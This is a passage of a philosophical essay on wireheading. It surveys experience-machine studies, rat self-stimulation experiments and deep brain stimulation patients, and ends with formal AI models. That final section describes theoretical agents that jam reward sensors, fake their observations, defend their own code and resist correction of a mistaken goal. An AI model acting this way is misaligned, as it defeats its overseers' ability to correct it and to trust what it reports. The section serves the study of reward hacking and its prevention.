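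The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland gave people no way to answer that the two lives were equally good, which is the hedonist's answer. This is a flaw, but it probably doesn't invalidate the results, since participants explained their choices and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. The "freebie" objection that Weijers and Nicholls raised against Lin also applies here and is more serious.

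Nearly everyone chooses reality when doing so means giving up no pleasure, but people divide roughly in half when it means giving up a lot. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still attributes refusals to enter the machine to status quo bias and risk aversion, and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. The surveys don't support a claim as strong as his title. Many of those who chose the machine for Boris may have thought reality mattered somewhat, and 45% chose reality for him even when that meant giving up a lot of pleasure.

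If 42% of people think the machine would be best for them, preference theory may imply that it would be good for a large minority. But the theory's defenders sometimes assume that few people are like Ruth's cousin Tom, who cares only about how his life feels.

The surveys can show which details change people's answers, but they can't settle whether a life in the machine is good, since a majority can be mistaken. Some of these details, such as whose life it is or where it began, should make no difference to which life is better. A philosopher who relies on people's refusal to enter the machine has to explain why their answers change with such details.

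### Pleasure without deception

Wireheading involves no deception, so surveys about the experience machine, which does, are indirect evidence about it. Hindriks and Douven also asked about a closer case, a pill taken every day for life that would make experiences almost exclusively pleasant without harming health. Acceptance rose from 29% for the machine to 53% for the pill.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the pill as a different thought experiment, because it changes how people feel without changing what they perceive. That makes it more useful for judging the wire, since it gives a person pleasure that her circumstances may not warrant without changing her beliefs. But it also lets her keep her job and her friends, so it is more like the current Smart's electrode operator uses in the evening than like Ruth's implant. A pill is also more familiar than a tank, and we can't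 tell from the study how much of the 24-point rise is due to that.

Inglis's pure pleasure machine, which gives a constant high like heroin's, is closer to the implant in its effect on a person's life. In a survey at a Chinese university, only 5.3% of participants agreed that a future with every sentient being connected to the machine would be good and worth aiming for.

The pill and the pleasure machine both offer pleasure without false beliefs, yet acceptance of one was ten times that of the other. Hindriks and Douven asked people about their own lives, while Inglis asked about everyone's future. The pill leaves ordinary life in place, and the machine replaces it. The participants also came from different groups. To find out which of these differences matter, researchers would have to vary them one at a time, for example by offering people the constant high for themselves alone, with and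 without a normal working day.

No survey seems to have done this, or to have asked people whether they would choose direct brain stimulation that would also change what they want. Most people would probably refuse Ruth's implant, but that is an extrapolation from studies of other devices.

### Which of an addict's desires people credit

Frankfurt thought that the unwilling addict's desire to refrain is more truly his own because he rejects his craving. Many people also see that desire as more truly his, but something other than his rejection of the craving may explain why they do.

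George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe (2014) asked people about the "true self", the deepest, most authentic part of a person. Participants read about somebody whose behaviour had changed and judged whether the new behaviour came from the true self or from a more superficial part of the person. They were more likely to attribute the change to the true self when it was morally good. A neglectful parent who becomes attentive, for example, seems to be discovering who he is. In another experiment, liberals and conservatives were each more likely to attribute changes to the true self when the changes fitted their own politics.

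Lee and Feldman, in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both experiments with 803 Americans and found the same patterns. They measured each effect with partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in answers that a factor explains once other factors are set aside. The effect for good and bad changes fell from 0.39 in the original to 0.20, which is still large, while the effect for politics rose from 0.04 to 0.35. The political effect is clear, but its two figures are not strictly comparable because Lee and Feldman changed the rating scale and let people call themselves independents.

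*Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (Knobe, 2024) discusses addiction through three stories about a woman called Sandra. In the usual story, she craves heroin and wishes she did not, and people place the craving outside her true self. In another, she feels a visceral aversion to heroin but wishes she could lose it, because her friends all use the drug. People tend to see this aversion as part of her true self, although they would place it outside if second-order desires decided the matter.

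In the remaining story, neither desire is good or bad. Sandra, a student, keeps staying up at night to read about one subject, but whenever she reflects, she concludes that she should study another and wishes she wanted to. Knobe says most people credit her desire for the subject she keeps reading about. He gives no figures in the post, so it is hard to judge how large this majority is. But if he is right, people give the endorsed desire less credit than the unreflective one when their opinion of heroin can't affect their answer.

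Sympathy for the unwilling addict is therefore poor evidence that meta-wants have authority. We may side with his wish to stop because we think he should. The same doubt applies to Nora, the depressed patient who wants to want food and company again, since nearly everyone thinks food and company are good for her.

Frankfurt's theory could survive this, because he might say that people's ordinary idea of the true self is confused and that his account improves on it. What people see as Sandra's true self may also be a bad guide to her interests, since she might be a born historian and still be better off studying law. But a defender of meta-wants would then need an argument for their authority that does not start from the heroin example. One such argument is that Ruth's approval is no evidence, because she would have approved however the implant turned out. This argument depends on how the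 implant works, and would apply equally if the implant had made her want to study law.

The experiments also help explain why a device that made a selfish man kind overnight seems less troubling than Ruth's implant. People may see his kindness as having been in him all along. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) describes similar effects on judgements about what a person values and even whether he is happy. The effect on judgements of happiness supports Smart's suggestion that "happy" is partly a word of approval.

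This makes it risky to let a doctor or guardian decide about an implant based on what they think the patient "really" wants. Two guardians with different values could sincerely reach opposite conclusions about the same patient, each believing they were following her wishes.

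## Brain stimulation in animals and patients

Doctors have had to make decisions like this about real implants. Since the middle of the twentieth century, surgeons have put electrodes into the brains of patients with chronic pain, epilepsy, Parkinson's disease and psychiatric illness. Some of these patients have asked for more current than their doctors would allow, and at least one begged the people around her to limit her access to it. None of them had an implant like Ruth's, but their cases, and the rat experiments from which Smart and Good took their examples, show how real electrodes can change wants.

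### Olds and Milner's rats

Olds and Milner found the effect by accident. At McGill University in Montreal, they had planned to explore a part of the midbrain that controls sleep, as Olds wrote in a 1956 article excerpted in HedWeb's *James Olds*. Olds put a rat in an open enclosure and pressed a button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had last received a shock.

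The next step was to let rats deliver the current themselves. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, tested 15 rats in a box with a lever that sent between 0.5 and 5 volts to an electrode in the brain. Each day a rat had three hours with the lever connected and half an hour with it disconnected. The experimenters counted a half-minute as time spent responding if the rat responded at least once during it. Afterwards they killed the rats and examined the brains under a microscope to see where each electrode had been. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a set of revision notes for students, gives the results by site:

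| Electrode site | Rats | Time responding, current on | Time responding, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate cortex | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Caudate nucleus | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |
| Tegmentum | 2 | 2–77% | 1–81% |

The other three rats, with electrodes elsewhere, responded at most 14% of the time whether the current was on or off.

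The lever gave the rats nothing except current, so the periods with the current off serve as the control. Rats with septal electrodes, towards the front of the brain, pressed most of the time when the current was on and seldom when it was off. One of the tegmentum rats pressed 81% of the time with the current off, so its pressing with the current on isn't evidence of reward. The medial geniculate rats pressed only when the current was off, presumably because they disliked the shock. Most sites had only one or two rats, so the table shows only roughly where stimulation is rewarding.

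Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported how often rats pressed a pedal in a box. Without any reward, a rat stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal lay in front of the only opening, and no more than about five times an hour after that. With a rewarding electrode, the rate rose to 200 an hour or more. It often reached 5,000 in the posterior hypothalamus and could reach 7,000 in one part of the tegmentum, or nearly two presses a second. Each press gave at most half a second of current, and the rat had to release the pedal and press again for more.

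A rat in a small box might press out of some sort of compulsion without seeking the current, so Olds also made rats run a maze for it. On the first run of each day, before they had received any current that day, they took over 100 seconds on day one, about 50 on day two, 30 on day three and 12 on day four. They were evidently heading for something they remembered. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that gave them increasingly painful shocks to the feet. Well-fed rats endured far more pain to reach the current than rats that had gone 24 hours without eating did to reach food.

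### Whether rats press until they die

Olds wrote that rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed the pedal for as long as they were physically able. When he left one of them with the pedal for 48 hours, it pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, or over 50,000 times, then slept, and then started again at the same rate. This differs from the common story that the rats in these experiments press until they die.

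Rats with electrodes further forward in the brain seemed satisfied much sooner. One with a septal electrode pressed the pedal 1,000 times an hour when it had access for only an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had access for 24 hours. In the account HedWeb excerpts, Olds's first rat pressed about once every five seconds. When Olds cut the current, the rat tried the lever a few more times and went to sleep.

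The starving rats come from a different kind of experiment. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, kept rats hungry and gave them access to food and current for only a limited time each day. The rats could press one bar for food or another for current, and some chose the current even though they were starving. A rat that always has food available does not face this choice, because it can press for current for hours and eat later.

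*Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation*, a 2015 rat study, tested whether the current itself reduces rats' appetite. The experimenters stimulated the medial forebrain bundle, a tract that carries dopamine fibres through the hypothalamus, continuously for up to six weeks. The rats lost weight at first, but their weight stabilised within one to three weeks and then rose with the current still on. The paper says this unambiguously refutes the old belief that the rewarding effect of such stimulation outweighs the need to eat. That seems too strong, because these rats did not control the current and could eat without missing any of it, whereas Routtenberg and Lindy's rats had to stop pressing for current whenever they ate. Ruth's implant would run by itself, so in this respect she would be more like the 2015 rats and might still have an appetite.

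### "Wanting" without "liking"

Olds thought his results supported the hedonistic view that animals act to gain pleasure as well as to avoid pain. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, writes that Olds and Milner "brought pleasure into the brain". But rats cannot report how the current feels, and their lever pressing shows only that they will work to receive it.

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, neuroscientists at the University of Michigan, argue that reward has at least two components, "wanting" (its motivational pull) and "liking" (the pleasure taken in it). They put both terms in quotation marks because the processes can occur without conscious thought.

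Berridge measures "liking" separately from effort by putting a solution directly into a rat's mouth and filming its face. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes. The rat does not have to seek the taste or choose to eat, so a rat with no motivation can still show whether it likes the taste.

Berridge and Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' brains. The rats no longer sought food and would have starved beside it, yet they licked their lips as usual when sugar reached their mouths. By contrast, mice with a mutation that leaves extra dopamine between their neurons ran more eagerly to a sweet reward, but their faces showed no sign that they liked it more. Dopamine therefore seems to control "wanting" much more than "liking".

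"Liking" depends on smaller areas. Berridge's group found "hot spots", each about a cubic millimetre in a rat, in the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum, two structures deep in the brain. An opioid drug in these spots makes a rat lick its lips more at sugar. In much of the rest of the nucleus accumbens, the same drug makes rats eat more without any sign that they enjoy the food more.

Yvain's *Are wireheads happy?*, an essay on the website LessWrong, applies this to the wire. It quotes an explanation that the brain generates desire more easily than pleasure, because it has several pathways for desire, while pleasure requires several opioid sites to be active together. The essay concludes that someone might go to great trouble to get a wire and end up unhappy but desperate to keep the current running. In a 1991 experiment that supports this worry, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein made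 rats eat eagerly by sending current into the hypothalamus. The rats' facial expressions suggested that they liked sugar no more than before, and if anything they showed more disgust.

But some electrodes do seem to produce pleasure. *What's in a "smile?"* (2004) describes a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder who smiled and became euphoric when doctors stimulated the region of the nucleus accumbens. So an electrode may or may not produce craving without pleasure, depending on its location and the strength of the current.

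This weakens the premise that the wired life is pleasant, if the evidence for that premise comes from the rats. A hedonist could tell Ruth to refuse an electrode if the only evidence that she would enjoy it was that animals pressed a lever. The philosophical argument is unaffected, because it assumes that the device produces bliss, but it is then about an imaginary device. An electrode that produced only craving would leave Ruth much like Parfit's addict, and on Heathwood's theory it would do her no good.

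### Robert Heath's patients

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist in New Orleans, let some of his patients stimulate their own brains. His *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, from the early 1960s, describes two of them and concludes that people will stimulate some regions very often for reasons other than pleasure. One man most often stimulated a site in the thalamus, which made him irritable. He felt that he was about to recall a memory, and kept pressing to make it clearer. Someone who only counted his presses would have wrongly concluded that he enjoyed this site most.

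Heath's best-known patient, identified in the reports as B-19, was a 24-year-old gay man with epilepsy who had been hospitalized repeatedly for suicidal depression, according to Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008). In 1972 Heath used B-19's electrodes to test whether pleasurable stimulation would encourage him to have sex with a woman, and the experiment included a session with a prostitute. Mind Hacks calls the experiment one of the more distasteful episodes in the history of gay conversion therapy.

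B-19 had consented, but that does little to excuse the experiment. American psychiatry still classed homosexuality as a disorder, and he was suicidal and depended on the doctors who proposed to change him, so his consent is weak evidence that he wanted to want women. Of all these cases, his comes closest to an attempt to install a desire by electrode, and the doctor decided which desire he ought to have.

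When B-19 controlled the stimulator, he reported pleasure, alertness and warmth, protested whenever the staff took it away, and pleaded to press a few more times. Berridge has questioned whether this was mainly pleasure, since someone who "wanted" the current without "liking" it would plead in the same way. B-19's reports of pleasure count against that interpretation, but we know of them only through investigators who hoped the stimulation would produce pleasure.

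### A patient who asked others to limit her access

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in the right side of her thalamus. Doctors had implanted it to relieve chronic pain, and she could adjust the current herself. She soon discovered that the current also produced erotic sensations. They were strongest when she kept the current at three-quarters of the maximum and added short bursts at full strength, though the stimulation never brought her to orgasm.

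According to the passage quoted by Mind Hacks, at its worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and her hygiene. She tampered with the device to get more current and developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She continued despite episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat. Over two years, she developed frequent anxiety attacks, a feeling of detachment from herself, and bouts of compulsive water-drinking, and she became almost completely inactive. When Portenoy and colleagues tested her during stimulation, the left side of her body became weak and lost feeling, her verbal abilities declined, and her stress hormones rose.

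The patient clearly enjoyed the current at first, so her case doesn't show craving without any pleasure. But she kept craving it while her life as a whole became miserable, and a hedonist would have advised her to stop.

At times she begged for limits on her access to the stimulator, but each time she demanded it back after a short break. She resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict in this respect. Asking such a patient what she wants while the current is off may not reveal what she really wants, because a craving can outlast the current that caused it, just as a smoker goes on craving between cigarettes. This woman demanded the stimulator when she was without it, and she may have begged for limits while she was still using it.

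A better reason to trust her pleas is that the craving is enough to explain her demands for the stimulator but does not easily explain why she asked for limits. Her family eventually pressured her to seek help, according to *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract in Nautilus from a book by the science writer Lone Frank.

Mind Hacks mentions a milder case from 2005, in which a man with Parkinson's disease grew fond of a "morphine like" sensation he got from switching his stimulator off and on. If the sensation depended on the switching, a steady current like Ruth's might not have produced it.

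### Patients who asked to stay happy

Most patients with stimulators depend on a doctor to change the setting. In Tübingen, Germany, a 33-year-old man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety needed a new battery for his stimulator, which sent current to his nucleus accumbens. The neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried several voltages and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety from 1 to 10. Nautilus describes his answers:

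| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | Roughly normal | Roughly normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts, the man said he felt as if he were high on drugs. At 5, the ecstasy felt almost out of control and most of his anxiety returned. He and Synofzik agreed on 3 volts. The next day, before going home, he asked for a higher setting. He felt fine but thought he needed to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks.

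Synofzik refused. He told the man that permanent rapture might be unhealthy, and that people should leave room for natural changes of mood so they can experience good events as good. The man gave in and went home, but he eventually stopped coming to his check-ups.

The request is hard to dismiss as a product of the stimulation, because the man was not euphoric when he made it and already knew what 4 volts felt like. But he had spent only a short time at that setting and could not know what weeks of it would do to him.

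In a 2012 article, "How Happy Is Too Happy?", Synofzik and two colleagues argued that doctors have no obligation to raise stimulation above a therapeutic setting just because a patient wants it. They wrote that patients do not decide how to calibrate a pacemaker. Frank objects that few people understand how to regulate a heartbeat but everyone is an expert on their own mood. Synofzik and his colleagues base their case on the lack of evidence that patients benefit, the risk of mania, and the cost, which Frank puts at $70,000 to $120,000 for the device and surgery. They don't claim that electrical happiness is wrong in itself, so better evidence and cheaper, safer devices would remove most of their objections.

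The psychiatrist Damiaan Denys gave a different reason for refusing a similar request. He had operated on a young woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder, but her compulsions did not diminish. At one setting of the device, she suddenly felt very happy and asked him to leave it there because she finally felt well. Denys replied that his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy, and he turned the device off, as he told a Dutch newspaper in 2007.

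One objection to this reason is that doctors already do things other than cure disease, such as prescribing beta blockers for stage fright and performing cosmetic surgery. A stronger reason for caution is that the woman made her request with the current on, so the current may have produced both her happiness and her wish to keep it. David DeGrazia and some other philosophers would still treat the new outlook as her own if she understood what had caused it and identified with it. That seems reasonable if the device has not affected her judgement. But Ruth would also understand and approve of what had happened to her, so she would meet the same conditions. Denys could have learned more by asking the woman again after switching the device off.

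Doctors who treat depression disagree about whether to aim for pleasure. In 2005 the neurologist Helen Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano published results from six patients with severe depression. They had stimulated area 25, a small part of the cortex that becomes active when people think of something sad. Their first patient felt a sudden calm, which she compared to seeing the first shoots of spring. The calm vanished when they turned off the current. Mayberg says she brings patients from minus 10 to 0, and that from there the responsibility is theirs. One woman who had once had an alcohol problem went home and waited to feel intoxicated, and Mayberg had to explain that the stimulation would not make her feel that way.

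Thomas Schlaepfer, one of Synofzik's co-authors, stimulates the medial forebrain bundle because he thinks the inability to feel pleasure is the central symptom of depression. Mayberg warns that people with electrodes in the reward system will "demand more and more current". Schlaepfer told Frank that he had never seen hypomania, a mild form of mania, in these patients, and that at worst too much current made them feel as if they had drunk too much coffee. His observation is reassuring about mania but does not quite answer Mayberg, since a patient could want more current without being manic. Nora, who wants to want things again, might be a candidate for either treatment, but Schlaepfer's aim is closer to what she is asking for.

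### A choice between two states of mind

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after surgeons implanted electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, the stimulation made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his judgement returned, but he moved so poorly that he could not leave his bed. They could find no setting between the two states, so they had to decide which state he should be in when they asked him to choose between them.

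He could live in a nursing home with a clear mind, or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself to an acceptable degree. His doctors considered him mentally incompetent while manic but competent to decide about his treatment when the stimulation was off, so they relied on what he said with it off. He chose the mania and the ability to move, and they had him legally committed to a psychiatric ward, as he wished.

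Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) state in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* that doctors should generally follow a competent patient's wishes about treatment, even against their own advice. Under this rule, doctors should follow the wishes a patient has when able to understand and weigh the options, which may be while the current is on. Clear-headed patients also sometimes choose a state in which they will be less clear-headed.

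This man had an advantage over Ruth and anyone considering Paul's vampires, because he had already lived in both states. He presumably accepted the mania because he wanted to be able to move. Like Ruth, though, he was agreeing to a life in which he would want different things and judge them differently. The commitment partly protected him from what he might do in that life, such as running up more debts.

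### Whose request counted

The table separates what each patient wanted from any sign of a want about wants.

| Patient | First-order want | Meta-want | State in which the patient spoke | Whose decision prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-19 | More stimulation | Unclear; his consent is weak evidence | Between presses, and as staff took the unit away | Heath's |
| Portenoy's patient | The current, as strong as possible | Apparently, not to give in to her craving | Demands after a break; state during her pleas unclear | Her own, until her family intervened |
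| Synofzik's patient | To be a little happier | None reported | On, at 3 volts | Synofzik's |
| Denys's patient | To go on feeling happy | None reported | On, at the happy setting | Denys's |
| Leentjens's patient | To be able to move | To accept a state that would change his wants | Off stimulation | His own |

The meta-wants listed in the table are partly inferences. Asking someone to take a stimulator away expresses, strictly speaking, a want about the stimulator. Portenoy's patient probably also wished that she did not crave stimulation, but she might only have wanted the sore on her finger to heal. Synofzik could have asked his patient whether he would be glad if, a month later, he wanted 5 volts. The answer would have shown whether he wanted only a better mood or was also willing to want more and more current.

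Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert hold that changes to a patient's values and self-understanding are not necessarily a problem, and that what matters ethically is whether the patient finds them disruptive or liberating. It makes sense to ask most patients this. Portenoy's patient could have given a useful answer even at her worst, because the device left her able to complain about it. But Ruth's doctors could not rely on her answer, because the implant would produce it.

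Doctors have mostly avoided this problem by keeping control of the settings. Synofzik's patient had to ask for more current, whereas Portenoy's patient could adjust it with a dial. Keeping control protects patients from a craving that grows each time they satisfy it, but it also leaves them dependent on one doctor's view of how happy they should be. Frank points out that once stimulation is a standard treatment, patients will be able to look for a doctor with a different view.

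Portenoy's patient shows that a person can stimulate her own brain compulsively while asking others to stop her, and Synofzik's patient shows that an electrode can take someone from a 2 to a 10. Neither case shows how often this happens. By 2011 more than 35,000 people had received deep brain stimulation for movement disorders, and reports of compulsive use are rare. But most patients cannot turn up the current themselves, so the small number of reports is weak evidence of what they would do if they could.

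Published cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert warn that publication bias is a serious danger with case histories, and mention a proposal to record every patient who receives an experimental form of the treatment in a central register. This would give better estimates of how often patients ask for more current or come to crave it. But it could not show what the wire would do to someone like Ruth, because everyone in the register would have been ill before the operation.

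## Formal models of agents that can alter their own reward

When an artificial agent is defined by a few equations, theorists can calculate in advance whether it would choose to wirehead and which part of its design determines that choice. Doctors using brain stimulation have to turn on the current and wait to see what the patient asks for.

### Two agents and a wire

Suppose an agent can either do a task, which pays a reward of 0.6 at every step, or connect itself to a wire, which pays 1. Its discount factor γ is 0.9, so a steady reward of r is worth

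r + 0.9r + 0.81r + … = r ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10r

The task is therefore worth 6 and the wire 10, so an agent that maximises reward takes the wire. It would do so even if connecting the wire took four steps without any reward, because the wire would still be worth 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.6. At five steps the value falls to 5.9, and the agent keeps working. A shorter delay is enough to keep a less patient agent at the task. If connecting takes one step, the agent chooses the wire only when γ is above 0.6.

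A second agent makes the same predictions, but its utility function gives 0.6 for each step of the task and nothing for anything else. It foresees that after connecting the wire it would stop working and collect a reward worth 10. It declines because it ranks both futures by its present utility function, which gives the wired future 0. This is current-utility evaluation, which judges every possible future, including those in which one's wants have changed, by the wants one has now. Ruth reasons this way if she refuses the implant for her brother's sake, knowing that she would later be glad to have it.

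### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave four idealised agents a way to deceive themselves. The agents are based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect learner, which considers every program that could be producing its observations. A "delusion box" sits between each agent and the world. With each action, the agent sends the box a short program, which the box applies to whatever the world sends back before the agent sees it. At first the box passes everything on unchanged.

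| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward, which arrives as part of its observations | Sets the reward permanently to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal quickly, as judged by its observations | Produces the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
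| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Avoids relying on it, because its own output teaches it little |

The reinforcement-learning agent first has to be confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to this, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects from honest work if there is a box. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), because in a world without a box the agent might earn the full reward of 1. Using the box is therefore certainly better once

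P > 1 ÷ (2 − r̄)

If honest work earns a reward of 0.6, the agent starts using the box by the time it is about 71% sure the box exists. Exploration can make it as sure as necessary.

Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. But this only helps if its designers want knowledge. A knowledge-seeking nurse, for example, would study a patient carefully but have no reason to cure him.

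In a second version, the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. Once a reinforcement-learning agent has fixed its reward at 1, it can lose that reward only if its code changes. Ring and Orseau argue that it will therefore behave exactly like an agent that aims only to preserve its own code, so it would defend its source of reward rather than passively enjoy it. Their argument covers a simplified case in which the agent's program either stays the same or turns into a "simpleton" that always takes the same action. The agent can also keep receiving accurate observations alongside its false reward, which lets it detect threats. A prediction-seeking agent has to give up accurate observations to benefit from the delusion box, which makes survival harder.

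### Utility functions about the world

Three of the four agents use the box because they define success by what they observe. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed defining it by the state of the world instead. He gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see but believes are resting in the kitchen. He cares about their happiness, which he estimates from his mental model of the world rather than from what he sees at the time. An artificial agent could likewise infer a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculate utility from the state of that model.

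One of Hibbard's examples amounts to three switches that turn on and off in a regular pattern. The agent can see two of them, and scores 1 whenever its own setting matches the third. It can work out the hidden switch from the visible ones, but at each step there is a 1% chance that the pattern breaks, so it has to keep watching. A delusion box would let the agent overwrite what it sees without changing the hidden switch, so it would have to rely on an increasingly outdated estimate. Its expected score would fall from about 1 towards 0.5, the score for guessing, so the agent chooses not to use the box.

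This protection depends on uncertainty. If the pattern never broke, an agent that had learned it could predict the hidden switch without looking. Hibbard acknowledges that such an agent would place no extra value on observing, so it would have no reason to avoid the box or to use it.

Designers also have to describe what the agent should care about before the agent has built the model that will contain it. Hibbard imagines a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent must find matches for "John Smith" and his health in its model. It has nothing to pursue if it finds no match, and a wrong match will lead it to pursue the wrong thing. Hibbard supports his proposal with two worked examples but does not prove it for agents in general.

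Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, explains why he does not become a methamphetamine addict. Using his model of the world, he predicts that addiction would stop him valuing his health and his wife, both of which he values now. This describes someone who refuses the drug well, but it fits the unwilling addict less well, because he can foresee the same consequences and take the drug anyway.

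### Agents that can rewrite what they want

An agent that cares about the world might still change what it cares about. In an example from Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, an agent plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens. Whether it uses the command depends on how it evaluates the future:

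- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on choosing actions as it does now.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, and correctly predicts that a changed agent will act differently.

To apply this to the task worth 6, suppose that after the rewrite the agent would sit idle and give every moment the full score of 1.

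| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of rewriting it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrites it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 0 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each result. A hedonistic agent can do no better than switch to a utility function that always returns 1. An ignorant agent may ruin itself by accident because it can't tell harmless changes from disastrous ones. A realistic agent whose first policy is optimal will make only changes that leave its later choices equally good by its original standard. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals. According to these theorems, whether it does so depends on how it evaluates its future.

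The hedonistic agent judges a change in its desires by the desires it would have afterward, while the realistic agent judges it by the desires it has beforehand. Preference theory faces the same choice about what is good for a person, and the theorems do not resolve it. They measure every agent's performance by its original utility function, so it is almost true by definition that the realistic agent does well.

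The results assume that the agent knows what each modification would do. They cover only changes the agent makes to its own utility function or directly to how it will choose its actions, but not tampering with the information or reward it receives. A realistic chess agent would not change its own goal, but if that goal is to maximize the reward the chess program reports, it might still hack the program to report a win.

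A realistic agent protects its goal only as a means of achieving it. If its goal is to win at chess, it keeps that goal because it would win fewer games with a different one. The theorem requires a utility function that ignores self-modification, so the agent cannot value having a particular goal for its own sake. It therefore lacks the kind of meta-want Frankfurt described, such as an unwilling addict's desire to lose a craving.

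The agent will therefore protect a mistaken goal just as firmly. Suppose its designers meant it to win games but mistakenly wrote a utility function that counts captured pawns. It would resist correction because it would foresee capturing fewer pawns afterward. Everitt and colleagues point out this problem. They also point out that if designers intend an agent's utility function to change as the agent learns more about what they want, a realistic agent will prefer to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. Current-utility evaluation leads Ruth to refuse the implant, but after the operation it would give her a reason to stop anyone from removing it.

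### Learning from reward without rigging the evidence

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) set out to define an agent that would learn what its designers want without wireheading. Their agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown "true" utility function, rather than trying to maximise reward itself.

This is not enough by itself. In their example, a chess agent can bring about either a neutral position or a lost one, and it is unsure what its designers want:

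| Hypothesis | Probability | Value of the neutral position | Value of the lost position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent should try to win | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| The agent should try to lose | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The agent can also jam its reward sensor. If it loses the game and jams the sensor at 1, only the second hypothesis will fit the evidence, so the agent will be certain that it was supposed to lose. It therefore gives this plan a value of 1, compared with 0 for the neutral position, and loses on purpose.

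To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter restrict what the agent may do. The agent can predict its reward in two ways. It can use its model of the world, which includes the state of its sensor, or it can use its hypotheses about what is valuable. It may take an action only if both methods agree about every state s that the action could lead to:

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

Here B is the probability that the sensor will report a reward of r, and C is the probability, according to the hypotheses, that the state is really worth r. In the lost position with a jammed sensor, B gives a reward of 1 a probability of 100%, but C gives it only 1/3. The agent may not take that action. If it loses with an honest sensor, the expected value is

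2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3

so it prefers the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent under this rule ranks its permitted actions by its present hypotheses about what is valuable, and cannot gain by rigging the evidence.

The agent can still learn from what it observes. Seeing milk in the fridge should make you more confident that there is milk, but deciding to look should not. Jamming the sensor is like holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes as you open the fridge, because you would see milk whether or not there was any.

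We can apply the rule to Ruth's approval of the implant. If she thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the wired life is good, but knows she will approve of it, her two predictions differ, so a version of the rule for people would forbid the operation even if the wired life were good.

Everitt and Hutter also tested the rule in a small simulation with 20 states, one for each combination of five situations and four sensor settings. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose the sensor setting that reported the maximum reward of 3. Under most parameter values, the agent restricted by the rule could choose only states in which the sensor was accurate.

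The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, so extending it to a long series of actions needs further work. Designers must also supply hypotheses whose predictions match the agent's model whenever the sensor is accurate, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this reliably. The rule also misses some false readings. In the neutral position, a sensor jammed at 0 passes the test because both hypotheses predict 0. Everitt and Hutter assume that sensors stay accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes, which leaves out accidents and sabotage by someone else.

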